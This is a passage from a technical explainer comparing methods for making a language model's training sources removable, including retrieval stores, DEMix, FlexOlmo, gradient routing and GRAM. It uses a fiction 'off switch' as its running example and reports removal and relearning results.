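Lower perplexity does not guarantee better prose either. *KNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation* (2023) reports that nearest-neighbour methods can reduce perplexity while making open-ended text worse. Geng and colleagues summarise earlier work in which the methods helped with only a narrow set of tokens and predictions became less reliable as the text grew longer. That is discouraging for the second editor, who wants help with pace and dialogue over many pages. A store of novels could supply a detail such as the name of a character's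 horse, but the skill of writing the scene has to come from weights that have never been trained on a novel.

A store can also make a model's predictions worse when it holds the wrong kind of text. Adding a store of mathematics textbooks raised the perplexity of Llama 3 8B on Wikipedia from 9.70 to 10.37. The first editor therefore has a reason to switch novels off even when they wouldn't add a false fact to the answer.

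The nearest-neighbour method is slow because it searches the store for every token. Min and colleagues measured 1,829 tokens per second for SILO's weights alone, 420 with passages in the prompt, and 27 with a thorough search of a billion-token store. A quicker search reached 71 tokens per second but raised perplexity from 14.2 to 14.6. Their machine had slow storage, so other hardware might narrow the gap. Limited memory models avoid much of this delay by searching only to look up facts.

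Stores also take up a lot of disk space. Geng and colleagues' store of 610 million tokens took up 44 gigabytes, 20 times as much as the text itself, even though the software compressed the keys. At that rate, the 3.8 billion tokens of creative writing that Wettig and colleagues found in their web corpus would need about 270 gigabytes. Because the keys are the model's internal vectors, a developer who replaces the model has to rebuild the store by running the new model over every novel. Fine-tuning changes the vectors too, and Feldman and colleagues list adapting an existing index to a fine-tuned model as an unsolved problem.

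## Separate experts for separate sources

A model needs some weights trained on fiction to learn the style of novels as well as their details. A developer can keep those weights separate by giving each source its own expert, trained only on that source, and can then switch fiction off by running the model without the fiction expert. How much fiction still leaks through depends on which layers the sources share.

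### DEMix: one expert per domain

In *DEMIX Layers*, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) replaced every feedforward layer in a transformer with eight parallel ones, one for each domain in their training text. The domains were news sentences, computer science papers, American court opinions, medical papers, web pages, news articles, Reddit comments and Amazon reviews. A document's domain was the dataset it came from.

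DEMix needs no trained router, because it assigns each training document to an expert by the document's label. A court opinion passes through the legal expert in every layer and doesn't update the other seven experts. But every document updates the attention layers and the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input), which all eight domains share. The smallest model used 125 million parameters at a time, out of 512 million in total, which implies about 55 million in each expert and 70 million in the shared layers. So although DEMix has no expert that is always on, more than half of the weights that process a given text were trained on every domain.

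When the model runs, nobody may know which domain a text belongs to, and some texts belong to several. DEMix estimates the domain from the text so far, using Bayes' rule:

P(domain j | text) = P(text | domain j) P(domain j) / Σₖ P(text | domain k) P(domain k).

Here P(text | domain j) is the probability the model gives the text when it uses only expert j. P(domain j) is the prior, the domain's estimated probability before the model reads the text. Setting the prior with a sample of about 100,000 tokens of similar text gave the best results. The model then combines the experts' outputs, weighting each by its domain's probability.

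Suppose a model has one expert for fiction and one for non-fiction, with equal priors, and the fiction expert gives the opening of a story four times the probability that the non-fiction expert does. The fiction expert then has a weight of 0.8 and the non-fiction expert 0.2. If the user switches fiction off, the sum includes only the non-fiction expert, whose weight becomes 1. This calculation needs no training, so it can't retain anything from fiction, whereas a trained router could.

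The domains also overlap, with Reddit comments estimated to be about 80 per cent Reddit, 11 per cent web pages and 8 per cent news articles. On these three domains, the largest model did worse than an ordinary model when it used only the expert matching the text's domain label. Its perplexity on Reddit was 30.6, against 28.4 for the ordinary model, and mixing the experts lowered it to 28.1. Gururangan and colleagues suggest that domains which overlap with others gain more from shared parameters. Novels overlap a great deal with other prose, so a fiction expert trained entirely separately may also perform worse.

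Averaged over all eight domains, models with separate experts did at least as well as ordinary ones. With 125 million active parameters, DEMix had a perplexity of 17.8, compared with 19.9 for an ordinary model trained for the same time on the same balance of text. With 1.3 billion, the figures were 13.4 and 13.6. Because the advantage nearly disappeared at the larger size, these results don't show that a much larger model would benefit. The researchers also assumed plenty of text for every expert, whereas Roland and colleagues designed GRAM partly for sources with little text.

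### DEMix against a retrained model

Gururangan and colleagues also tested how closely disabling an expert matches retraining without its domain. For each domain, they measured the smallest model's perplexity with the matching expert on and off, then trained another DEMix model from scratch without that domain. The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, gives the rise in perplexity from disabling the expert as a share of the rise from retraining.

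| Domain | Expert on | Expert off | Retrained without the domain | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News sentences | 13.7 | 25.5 | 30.4 | 71% |
| Computer science papers | 15.7 | 22.4 | 25.4 | 69% |
| Court opinions | 8.9 | 20.9 | 22.7 | 87% |
| Medical papers | 12.4 | 18.6 | 21.9 | 65% |
| Web pages | 20.9 | 27.3 | 25.4 | 142% |
| News articles | 18.9 | 26.7 | 25.0 | 128% |
| Reddit comments | 34.4 | 47.8 | 51.3 | 79% |
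| Amazon reviews | 20.5 | 39.0 | 43.0 | 82% |
| Average | 18.2 | 28.5 | 30.6 | 83% |

On average, disabling the expert closed about 83 per cent of the gap. This average overstates how well the method works, because on web pages and news articles the model with the expert off did worse than the one that had never seen the domain. For the other six domains together, the share is 77 per cent. The rest is leakage, presumably mostly in the shared attention layers and embeddings. The researchers warn that removing an expert does not guarantee that the model has forgotten the expert's domain.

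The retrained models were not perfect references either. The computing cluster required eight experts, so the researchers filled the empty place with an expert trained on out-of-copyright books from Project Gutenberg. Those books could have taught the retrained models general prose that helps with web pages and news, which would explain the two results above 100 per cent. In a separate experiment, the web-page expert matched Gutenberg text better than any other existing expert did. If the books helped on the other domains too, a reference trained without them would have had higher perplexity there, and the shares in the table would be lower.

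The removal test covered only the smallest model and measured only perplexity. Gururangan and colleagues did not run a relearning test, which might have shown how much of the removed source the shared layers still held.

They also added experts to a finished DEMix model, which avoids the leakage. They copied the existing expert closest to the new text and trained only the copy. Adding eight such experts, one of them for Gutenberg books, cut the largest model's average perplexity on the new domains from 17.0 to 12.5 without raising it on the original ones. Disabling an added expert restores the earlier model exactly, as with an adapter.

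### Experts that share less

*Branch-Train-Merge* (2022) trains each expert independently as a complete language model for one domain. Developers can add or remove experts, combine their predictions, or average their weights into a single model.

As with SISA, leaving the fiction model out of the combined predictions removes everything it learned from its own training, but what the experts' shared starting model had learned from novels remains. If the developer averages the models' weights instead of combining their predictions, switching off fiction requires keeping the separate models and averaging them again without the fiction one.

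*Branch-Train-MiX* (2024) turns such models into a single mixture of experts. It keeps their feedforward layers as separate experts, averages their attention layers and fine-tunes the combined model. This joint training lets every source influence every part of the network, so disabling an expert no longer removes its source.

Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues (2023), in *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture*, took their standard from computer security. In a coding assistant, for example, an engineer's suggestions must not depend in any way on code that the engineer may not see. The formal version, called non-interference, considers two training sets D and D′ that are identical in every source the user may access and can differ in all the others. It requires that

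output distribution of M_D(a, x) = output distribution of M_D′(a, x) for every prompt x,

where M_D is the model trained on D and a is the list of permitted sources. For a fiction switch, this means that a developer could replace all the novels with cookery books, or with nothing, and retrain. With fiction off, the probability of every possible answer would stay the same. The retrained reference is the case in which D′ contains no fiction at all. Tiwari and colleagues also define a looser version, in which the probabilities may differ by a factor of up to e^ε, but they leave it to future work.

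To meet the strict standard, they froze GPT-2, an older OpenAI model trained on public text, and trained a separate adapter for each source. For each prompt, the software picks the most relevant adapters, usually three, from those the user may access and combines their predictions using Bayes' rule, as DEMix does.

The choice of adapters must not depend on forbidden sources either, which rules out a router trained on all the sources. In one method, the software represents the prompt as a vector and compares it with an average vector for each permitted source. A faster method sorts all the sources into clusters in advance and searches only the nearest cluster. The software recalculates each cluster's centre from permitted sources alone, but the forbidden sources still influence how the others are grouped. A forbidden source could in principle affect which adapters run, so the slower method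 is safer.

Tiwari and colleagues tested the design on 50 Reddit communities, treating each as a separate source and trying 500 random sets of permissions. When users could access every source, perplexity was about 38 per cent lower than with GPT-2 alone. Fine-tuning one model on all the communities lowered it by 48 per cent. Responses took at most 1.9 per cent longer when the three adapters ran in parallel on separate processors.

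Excluding the community a text came from made little difference when many others were available. The largest improvement was about 8 per cent smaller than when that community could be included. This does not mean the switch failed, because a model retrained without that community could also have learned from similar ones. Likewise, someone who switches off one publisher's novels may barely notice a difference if another publisher's stay on.

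As with any adapter, the guarantee does not cover what the base model already learned. Switching off fiction therefore requires a base model trained without it, as in the FlexOlmo design by Shi and colleagues.

### How FlexOlmo works

Shi and colleagues used Wettig and colleagues' classifier to remove news and creative writing from a large collection of web text, then trained a public model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of what remained. The creative writing, about 202 billion tokens, became one of seven restricted sets. The others were news, mathematics, code, academic papers, educational text and Reddit posts. Each set represents text whose owner will not share it, so each owner has to train an expert without seeing anyone else's data.

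The obvious method is for each owner to continue training a copy of the public model. But the copies drift apart, and their layers then work badly together. FlexOlmo avoids this by training each expert next to a fixed copy of the public one:

1. The owner places two copies of the public model's feedforward layers side by side, as two experts.
2. The owner freezes one copy, along with the attention layers and everything else from the public model.
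3. The other copy trains on 50 billion tokens of the owner's text, together with a part of the router that decides when to use it.

Every owner's expert is trained with the same frozen public expert and the same attention layers, which makes it likely to work with the other owners' experts too. In a smaller experiment with four experts, the merged model's average score was 46.7 with this paired training and 38.8 without it.

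In each layer, the router has one vector r per expert. It scores an expert for a token by taking the dot product r · x, where x is the token's vector. The owner initializes r by running 1,000 documents through a separate embedding model and averaging the resulting vectors. The vector r then trains along with the expert. The public expert's vector stays frozen, so all owners measure their scores against the same baseline.

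Paired training leaves one problem. The fiction expert has only ever competed with the public expert, so after the merge it may take tokens that the news expert would handle better. Shi and colleagues add a negative number b to each new expert's score, so that the fiction expert beats the public one only if

r_fiction · x + b_fiction > r_public · x.

In a hypothetical example, a token scores 2.0 for the public expert and 2.3 for the fiction expert, and b is −0.5. Adding b lowers the fiction score to 1.8, so the public expert scores higher. For that to change, the fiction score would have to be above 2.5 before b is added, which limits the fiction expert to text that clearly resembles its source. Leaving out b lowered the average score in the smaller experiment from 46.7 to 45.8.

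Merging requires no further training. The developer puts the experts side by side and stacks their vectors into one router. For each token, the router chooses the four highest-scoring of the eight experts. To switch fiction off, the developer removes the fiction expert and its vector, and the router chooses four from the remaining seven.

Shi and colleagues also tried an optional final step. Each owner trains a classifier to tell its own text from public text and uses it to find the public documents that most resemble its own text. The developer then trains all the router's vectors together on these documents and other public text.

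### What the creative writing expert adds

To test creative writing, Shi and colleagues gave each model the first four lines of each of 100 poems and asked it to continue them. The language model Llama 3.3 70B scored the continuations for craft, theme and clarity. The table compares these scores with those for continuing news articles and solving mathematics problems, and with the average over all the tests. All scores are out of 100.

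| Model | Poems | News | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 47.8 | 76.0 | 8.2 | 42.4 |
| Creative writing expert | 67.5 | 56.9 | 1.7 | 31.7 |
| Educational text expert | 51.8 | 57.6 | 13.6 | 41.6 |
| Branch-Train-Merge, two experts per input | 54.4 | 73.6 | 23.1 | 47.6 |
| FlexOlmo, router not tuned | 60.1 | 78.2 | 52.1 | 51.3 |
| FlexOlmo, router tuned | 62.2 | 80.7 | 48.5 | 52.4 |

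The creative writing expert scored about 20 points higher on poems than the public model, and the merged model kept roughly three-quarters of that gain. The expert alone was much worse at almost everything else, but merging avoided most of that loss. This is encouraging but indirect evidence for the editor working on a novel, because most of the poems in the collection date from the Renaissance, and continuing a poem doesn't test dialogue or pace.

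Separation had a modest effect on general ability. In the four-expert experiment, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8 after router tuning. An ordinary mixture of experts trained on the combined sources scored 46.3 with the same amount of computation, which was enough for only half the data, and 51.5 with twice the computation and all the data.

The modules are large, however. Adding seven increases the model from 7 billion parameters to 37 billion, of which 20 billion are active at a time. *FlexMoRE* (2026) proposes experts of different ranks, some of which could be much smaller.

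Shi and colleagues tested switching off the news expert. This lowered the score for continuing news articles and had little effect on unrelated tests. The result shows that the expert contributes to news writing, but it is a weak test of removal because the score had little room to fall. The public model, trained without the restricted set, already scored 76.0 on news, against 80.7 for the merged model. Removing the creative writing expert would have been more informative, because the gap on the poem test is three times as large, but they did not test this.

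They also checked whether someone could extract training text from the experts. They gave models the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 documents from the mathematics set and sampled ten continuations per document. A document counted as extracted if any continuation was at least 90 per cent similar to the original. The rate was 1.6 per cent for the mathematics expert alone and 0.7 per cent for FlexOlmo with that expert included. The public model, which had not been trained on the set, reached 0.1 per cent, apparently because some openings have only one likely continuation.

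These rates matter most to an owner deciding whether to share an expert. Shi and colleagues advise owners of sensitive text to add formal privacy protection during training. FlexOlmo's rate with the mathematics expert off would be more useful for judging whether a source can be switched off. If removal works, that rate should be close to 0.1 per cent, although other experts trained on similar material could raise it a little.

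### How far the guarantee holds

According to Shi and colleagues, removing a module "guarantees complete removal of its associated data". The design supports this claim if the developer skips router tuning. In that case, the creative writing set never affects the attention layers, the public expert, or the other owners' experts and router vectors, so removing its own expert and vector leaves the same model the developer would have built without the set.

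Shi and colleagues report neither a retrained reference nor a relearning test. These omissions matter less for the untuned model than they did for DEMix, because a reference built by the same procedure without the creative writing set would have the same weights as the switched-off model. The two would therefore relearn fiction at the same speed, and either test would mainly catch programming errors.

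Router tuning weakens the guarantee. During tuning, the creative writing expert is part of the model, so its outputs affect the corrections to every other expert's vector. Its owner's classifier also helps choose the documents used for tuning. These effects remain in the other vectors after a user switches fiction off.

The router is unlikely to store a plot or an author's style, because it has only about a million of the model's 37 billion parameters and is tuned entirely on public text. But after tuning, the model with the expert switched off is no longer identical to one that never had the expert. Comparing it with a model retrained without the expert would help show how much they differ. A developer who needs a guarantee that the two are identical can keep the untuned router, which lowers the average score by about one point, or tune the router again without the fiction expert and the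 documents its owner chose.

Fiction outside the creative writing set is a bigger problem for switching fiction off. If the classifier missed a tenth of the creative writing in the web text, about 22 billion tokens of it would remain in the public collection, and the public model would have trained on roughly 9 billion of them. FlexOlmo cannot switch off what the public model learned from those tokens, because the public expert and the attention layers are always available.

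The other restricted sets may contain fiction too. The educational text expert beat the public model on poems, perhaps because its digitised documents include literature. The Reddit set contains text written by another model, since GPT-4o mini rewrote the posts as exam questions. FlexOlmo's guarantee therefore covers only a particular set of files, which is enough to honour a licence but not enough for the editor checking the history of London.

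Like GRAM, FlexOlmo allows sources to be switched off in only one direction. Users can switch off its creative writing expert but not the public web text, because the expert needs attention layers trained on that text.

### Later work on removable experts

FlexOlmo's experts learned from raw text, but most people use models that have also gone through post-training. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that shares several authors with FlexOlmo, reports that freezing the shared layers does not work well at this stage. The researchers trained experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety. The tool-use expert had to learn new tokens for calling outside software. It scored 46.4 on tool use with the embeddings and output layer unfrozen, but only 20.3 with them frozen, barely above the 19.6 of a model with no such training. In reinforcement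 learning, where a model is trained on tasks with rewards for correct answers, the mathematics expert did not improve until the researchers unfroze the attention layers as well.

Each expert therefore ends up with its own version of the shared layers, and Morrison and colleagues average these versions when they merge the experts. The merged model performs well, averaging 49.1 compared with 50.5 for a model retrained on everything together. But the averaged layers include a contribution from every expert, so deleting one expert no longer removes its source completely. The new router also retains information from the deleted source, because it trains on examples from all the domains.

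A developer could restore the guarantee by keeping each expert's version of the shared layers, averaging them again without the unwanted one, and retraining the router. This takes little compute for one source, since the router needed only 5 per cent of the fine-tuning examples, but covering every combination of seven sources would require 128 routers. *Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models* (2026) discusses a similar choice for another way of merging experts. It recommends keeping the full average when perfect unlearning is unnecessary, and otherwise offers an average that changes when experts are removed.

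Developers may not face this choice with fiction. Morrison and colleagues kept the shared layers frozen while their mathematics and code experts trained on large amounts of raw text, and unfroze them only to teach assistant behaviour. A developer could first train the public model as an assistant, without any fiction, and then add an expert trained on novels with everything else frozen. Morrison and colleagues did not test such an expert, and it might write good prose but follow instructions badly.

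*MetaMoE* (2026) raises a privacy objection to FlexOlmo's router. An expert's vector starts as the average of vectors for the owner's private documents, so sharing it reveals something about those documents. *MetaMoE* mixes in vectors from public text to hide the private average. Its comparison with FlexOlmo somewhat overstates the exposure, because FlexOlmo's owners train the vector further before sharing it and others don't receive the exact average. The concern is about sharing an expert while it is on, since removing the expert also removes its vector.

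All these designs require the developer to separate the sources before the relevant training begins. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to move knowledge into removable experts after a model had learned it. Their method, REX, starts from an ordinary mixture of experts and identifies the experts that dangerous text uses much more often than general text does. It copies them to make new experts and scales down the originals. In further training, dangerous text updates only the new experts, while general text updates only the old ones and cannot use the new ones. Extra penalties train the router to keep the two kinds of text apart. The developer can then delete the new experts before releasing the model.

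In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, deleting the new experts lowered the score on a test of hazardous biology by 48.4 percentage points and changed the score on a general knowledge test by less than 3 points. Some of the hazardous knowledge stayed in the old experts and in the attention layers, which REX does not retrain during the move. Jin and colleagues therefore follow the deletion with a light round of an unlearning method that scrambles the model's internal activations on dangerous topics. This comes closer to suppressing the remaining knowledge than to removing it.

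They also tested whether the knowledge came back during ordinary fine-tuning. After 250 million tokens, the hazardous-biology score of a model treated with the best competing method rose from 44.1 to 78.3 per cent, close to the original model's 83.2. With REX it rose from 32.4 to 42.8. But REX puts the removable experts back for this fine-tuning and deletes them again afterwards, so they can absorb some of what returns. The result is therefore better evidence that REX works for a developer who controls the whole process than it is of what an outsider could recover by fine-tuning the released model, which no longer has those experts.

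Moving fiction out of a finished model would probably be harder than moving hazardous biology. REX relies on finding experts that activate far more on one kind of text than on the rest, and novels have too much in common with other prose to have many such experts. EMO, by Wang and colleagues, instead encourages experts to specialise during pretraining, without source labels.

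## One training run with updates steered by source

In FlexOlmo, an owner's text cannot influence the shared layers because those layers finish training before the owner's expert starts training. A developer who holds all the text can instead train a single network on all of it at once and control which weights each source may change. The fiction module then learns alongside the core, and a user can switch it off later, but some of what the model learns from fiction can still reach the core.

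### How gradient routing works

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the method. Gradient routing multiplies parts of the gradient by a mask that depends on where the text came from. A mask of 1 lets an update through, a mask of 0 blocks it, and a value in between weakens it. To apply the mask to a layer's output a, the software replaces a with

m × a + (1 − m) × stop(a),

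where m is the mask and stop(a) has the same value as a but counts as a constant when the software computes the gradient. Whatever m is, the result equals a, so the mask has no effect on the prediction. When m is 0, the weights that produced a receive no update through this output.

Suppose each layer has a core and a fiction module, and the model adds their outputs together. In an invented example, a novel contains the words "Don't go, she whispered". The core contributes 2.0 to the model's score for "whispered" and the fiction module contributes 0.5. In the strictest version of the method, a training step on this batch of fiction works as follows:

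1. The core and the module both process the text, which gives "whispered" a score of 2.5.
2. The software computes the loss and the gradient. An ordinary update would raise both contributions by 0.1.
3. The mask blocks the core's share of the update. The module's contribution rises to 0.6 and the core's stays at 2.0.

The next batch is non-fiction, and includes a newspaper report in which "said" follows "she":

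1. The software turns the fiction module off, so "whispered" has a score of 2.0.
2. The gradient favours a lower score, because "whispered" was the wrong word.
3. The core's contribution falls to 1.9. The module doesn't change, because it took no part in the prediction.

"Whispered" now scores 2.5 with fiction on and 1.9 with fiction off, and training on the novel did not affect the lower score. The module only has to learn how novels differ from other prose.

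Cloud and colleagues tested a looser version on short children's stories. They wanted to remove what a 28-million-parameter model learned from stories containing words such as "forest", "tree" or "woodland", which made up about a fifth of the text. They added neurons to the model and steered the updates from selected words in these stories towards them. After training, they deleted the added neurons and briefly fine-tuned the model on the other stories to repair the damage. When every forest story was labelled, data filtering made the forest stories hardest to relearn. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more than filtering did, but it also made the model worse at predicting the other stories.

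A larger test used a model of 700 million parameters and steered updates from only 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine". Deleting the chosen neurons raised the loss by about 1.7 on virology text and 1.9 on ordinary web text, so it did a lot of general damage. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on web text for 32 steps and retrained it on two virology documents. Its loss stayed 0.18 above the original level on virology and 0.03 above it on web text. The lasting effect was selective but small, and the comparison somewhat overstates the selectivity because the model had much more web text than virology text to recover with.

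### Selective Gradient Masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) masks the gradients of individual weights instead of a layer's output. Masking the output cuts off the signal that earlier layers learn from, and it leaves some weights open to updates they should not receive. The paper's method, Selective Gradient Masking, computes the whole gradient as usual and then sets the entries for protected weights to zero. It reserves a few neurons and one attention head in each block for the source the developer wants to remove. The table gives the method's rules, with fiction as that source.

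| Text | Parameters that make the prediction | Fiction parameters learn | Other parameters learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as fiction | All | Yes | No |
| Uncertain | All | Yes | Yes |
| Labelled as non-fiction | All except the fiction parameters | No | Yes |

The middle row is for text that a classifier cannot place with confidence. The researchers also put most of their ordinary text there and applied the strict non-fiction rule to only 10 to 25 per cent of it, which was enough to teach the model to work without the removable parameters.

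In one experiment, researchers trained a 64-million-parameter model on 1.2 billion tokens of children's stories, half in English and half in Spanish translation. They then removed the parameters reserved for Spanish, which were one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 feedforward neurons in each block. With 1 per cent of the Spanish text unlabelled, the model was then almost as bad at Spanish as a model trained only on English. In English, it was about as good as a model trained on filtered text was 80 per cent of the way through its training.

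Shilov and colleagues also measured leakage. They trained ordinary models on the English stories plus varying amounts of Spanish, to find how much Spanish an ordinary model needs to reach a given loss. They then defined

leakage = (Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs for the same loss) / (unlabelled Spanish tokens in the masked model's training).

The training data for one masked model included 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens, a fifth of all the Spanish. With its Spanish parameters deleted, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens, which is 0.7 per cent of the unlabelled amount, so leakage was 0.7 per cent. Leakage under data filtering would be 100 per cent by definition, because unlabelled Spanish trains the ordinary weights like any other text. At this model size, leakage stayed between 0.5 and 2 per cent with up to 40 per cent of the Spanish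 unlabelled. It was higher in smaller models, the smallest of which had 8 million parameters.

The trend with size is encouraging, but even the largest of these models was tiny. Spanish is also unusually easy to separate from English because the two languages share so few words, so leakage between novels and biographies would probably be higher.

The researchers' test on Wikipedia comes closer to that case. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on 3.7 billion tokens and removed the articles about biology, which made up 3.7 per cent of the text. For comparison, a weak filter left out the biology articles, and a strict filter also left out medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table shows how much less computation an ordinary model trained on everything would need to reach the same loss. A high figure means the model is bad at the subject.

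| Subject | Weak filter | Strict filter | Selective Gradient Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry and the environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| General knowledge | −10% | −15% | 5% |

The negative figures arise because the filtered models used the computation saved on biology to train on other subjects. Masking removed slightly more biology than either filter, probably because articles with other labels also contain some biology. This is an advantage for a developer worried about dangerous knowledge, but a source switch is judged against the retrained reference, which here is the model trained without the biology articles. That model lost only 7 per cent on neighbouring subjects, compared with 38 per cent under masking. A fiction switch that removed too much in the same way might damage the model's knowledge of memoirs and literary criticism.

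Shilov and colleagues then tested relearning by fine-tuning each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as the ordinary model. The masked model needed 92 million tokens of biology, the same as the strictly filtered one, and the weakly filtered model needed 85 million. A model treated after training with an unlearning method that scrambles internal activations needed only 13 million. Masking had therefore removed most of the biology knowledge. In another comparison, which matched the models for general knowledge, the masked model at first relearned faster than the weakly filtered one, so masking had evidently suppressed a little of the biology knowledge rather than removing it.

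The model also has to perform well when the source is on, and strict masking did badly at this. Before the researchers deleted anything, an ordinary model could have matched the masked model at biology with 85 per cent less computation. The few reserved neurons could not learn the subject while biology text was kept from updating the rest of the network. In another version, the researchers reserved 256 neurons instead of 64 and let biology text update the embeddings and some other shared weights. An ordinary model could have matched this version with 30 per cent less computation when biology was on and 88 per cent less when it was off, compared with 95 per cent less for filtering. Letting biology text update the shared weights improved the model with the source on but made the removal less complete.

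### GRAM's core and modules

Roland and colleagues designed GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules) to perform well in both settings and to handle several sources at once. In each block, it adds a small feedforward module for every restricted source. The output of the layer is

h_out = Σ mᵢ Eᵢ(h_in),

where h_in is the vector entering the layer, E₁ is the core and the other Eᵢ are the modules. Each mᵢ is 1 if that part is on and 0 if it is off, and m₁ is always 1. With fiction as the only restricted source, the layer computes core(h_in) + fiction(h_in) when fiction is on and core(h_in) when it is off. There is no router. Labels decide which modules are active during training, and the user or the company decides afterwards. The attention layers and embeddings belong to the core.

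Two probabilities control how strictly the training separates the sources:

- *Auxiliary spread* applies to fiction batches. The core and the fiction module both process the text and the module always learns from it. The core also learns from it with this probability.
- *Core robustness* applies to non-fiction batches. The core always learns from them. With this probability, the software also turns on one module, chosen at random, and lets it learn too.

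In the two main experiments behind Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, the general weights learned from some of the restricted batches, although the paper describes them as frozen while the model learns from a restricted source. Roland and colleagues set the share of these batches, called auxiliary spread, to 30 per cent in one experiment and 50 per cent in the other.

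They did this because sharing helps the model. On children's stories, with core robustness at 0.5, raising auxiliary spread from 0 to 1 increased the compute ratio from 0.88 to 1.04 on topics that were switched on. The ratio also rose from 0.69 to 0.89 on topics that were switched off, because more of what the model learned about them ended up in the core.

Core robustness is the probability that a module is active when the model trains on ordinary text. If a module never processes ordinary text in training, its output later interferes with the core's predictions on such text. With core robustness at 0, the compute ratio on ordinary stories was 0.98 with every module off but 0.87 with one on. At 0.4 to 0.8, both ratios were about 0.93. At 1, the core came to rely on having a module active, and the ratio with every module off fell to 0.79.

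If both probabilities were zero, the core would never learn from fiction, or from non-fiction while the fiction module was active. Given the same schedule, its weights would receive the same updates as in a run on non-fiction alone, so switching off the fiction module would remove the influence of fiction exactly. The experiments always kept at least one probability above zero. A developer who needs a guarantee could set both to zero, but the model would then handle ordinary text less well with the fiction module on.

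### Switching off story topics

GRAM's clearest test used topics of children's stories as the sources. The collection contains 2 million stories written by a language model, each with one of 48 topics. Roland and colleagues gave each of four topics (deadlines, alien encounters, bygone eras and cultural traditions) its own module and used the other 44 to train the core. They tested the 26-million-parameter network with every module off and with each module on alone, then compared these five settings with five models trained on filtered data.

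They also tried four other methods:

- Low-rank adapters, one per topic, on a model trained only on the 44 core topics.
- Full copies of a core-only model, each fine-tuned on one topic mixed with core stories.
- MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about text on the unwanted topics.
- DEMix, with a separate expert for each topic and one for the core stories.

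All the methods except filtering used the same amount of training compute as one ordinary model. The table gives average compute ratios, where 1 matches an ordinary model trained on all the stories.

| Method | Core topics | Topics on | Topics off | Topics off, after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Low-rank adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
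| Fine-tuned copies | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

GRAM came within 0.02 of the filtered models, which are the retrained references, in every column. Even the filtered models have high ratios for topics that were off, because children's stories have so much in common. In the relearning test, 128 short passages per topic raised both GRAM and the filtered models by 0.09. This suggests that GRAM was learning the material anew rather than recovering hidden knowledge.

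Relearning raises MaxEnt's figure from a respectable 0.84 to 0.98, so MaxEnt had mostly suppressed the topics rather than removed them. The adapters' low figures with topics off aren't evidence of better removal, because their base model was also worse at the core topics. DEMix's figures are low everywhere because its experts for the four topics had little text to learn from. A fiction expert would not have this problem.

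Switching off a module changes the stories GRAM writes. One prompt describes a boy called Samuel who wakes before dawn to a strange whirring noise. With the alien module on, GRAM continued with a small glowing alien that had big round eyes. With the module off, Samuel looked out and saw tiny robots working in the fields. A model trained on data with the alien stories filtered out also wrote about a robot. Both could still write a story about a mysterious noise, but neither included a spaceship.

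Roland and colleagues also increased the number of topics with modules from 4 to 20, keeping the topics' combined share of the text at 20 per cent. Performance stayed roughly constant on core topics and on topics whose modules were left on. The ratio for topics whose modules were off rose from about 0.65 to 0.74, perhaps because each module had less text to learn from.

### Scientific papers and code

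The next experiment used a model of 800 million parameters and real text, which divides less neatly into topics than generated stories do. The core trained on about 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and general scientific papers. Four modules covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, with about 40 million tokens each. The researchers put general papers in the core so that it would learn the format of a paper, and turning a module off would mainly remove knowledge of its subject. For fiction, a developer might instead want the module to learn the form, because form is much of what the editor working on a novel needs.

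GRAM again came close to the filtered models with subjects switched on, with subjects switched off, and after the relearning test. It took one training run instead of the five needed for the filtered models. Low-rank adapters did about as well as GRAM, while fine-tuning reversed most of MaxEnt's effect. All these results concern prediction loss, so they don't show how well a model answers questions about a subject that has been switched off.

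GRAM and adapters match closely, but of the two, only adapters offer exact removal when the labels are correct, because their base model has never trained on the restricted text. Their limited capacity could still be a problem with a source as large as fiction. Roland and colleagues also tested GRAM with adapters instead of feedforward modules, and the fine-tuning method with feedforward modules instead of adapters. Neither change made much difference, so the important difference between the two methods is how they train the extra parts.

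When the researchers turned on all four modules together, GRAM predicted virology as well as it did with the virology module alone, although it had never trained with every module active. The other model got worse in every category when all four of its adapters were on. Four modules that work in any combination give 16 versions of a model from one training run. Roland and colleagues do not yet know why GRAM's modules combine better than the adapters.

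Modules can also be partly on. When the researchers multiplied the virology module's output by a number rising from 0 to 1, the compute ratio on virology rose steadily to about 0.98, and performance on core text hardly changed. A novelist could in principle adjust a fiction module in the same way, though a module at half strength does not correspond to any retrained reference.

The researchers trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with core text growing from about 1 billion to 99 billion tokens. They kept the restricted text at 1 per cent of that amount. At every size, GRAM and the adapters gave results close to those of data filtering. As models grew, the compute ratio fell on subjects that were switched off, and relearning recovered less. This is probably because a small model's progress on virology papers comes mostly from learning English, which it can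 do from any text, while a larger model also learns details found only in the papers. If the same is true of novels, a large model would lose more than a small one when fiction is switched off.

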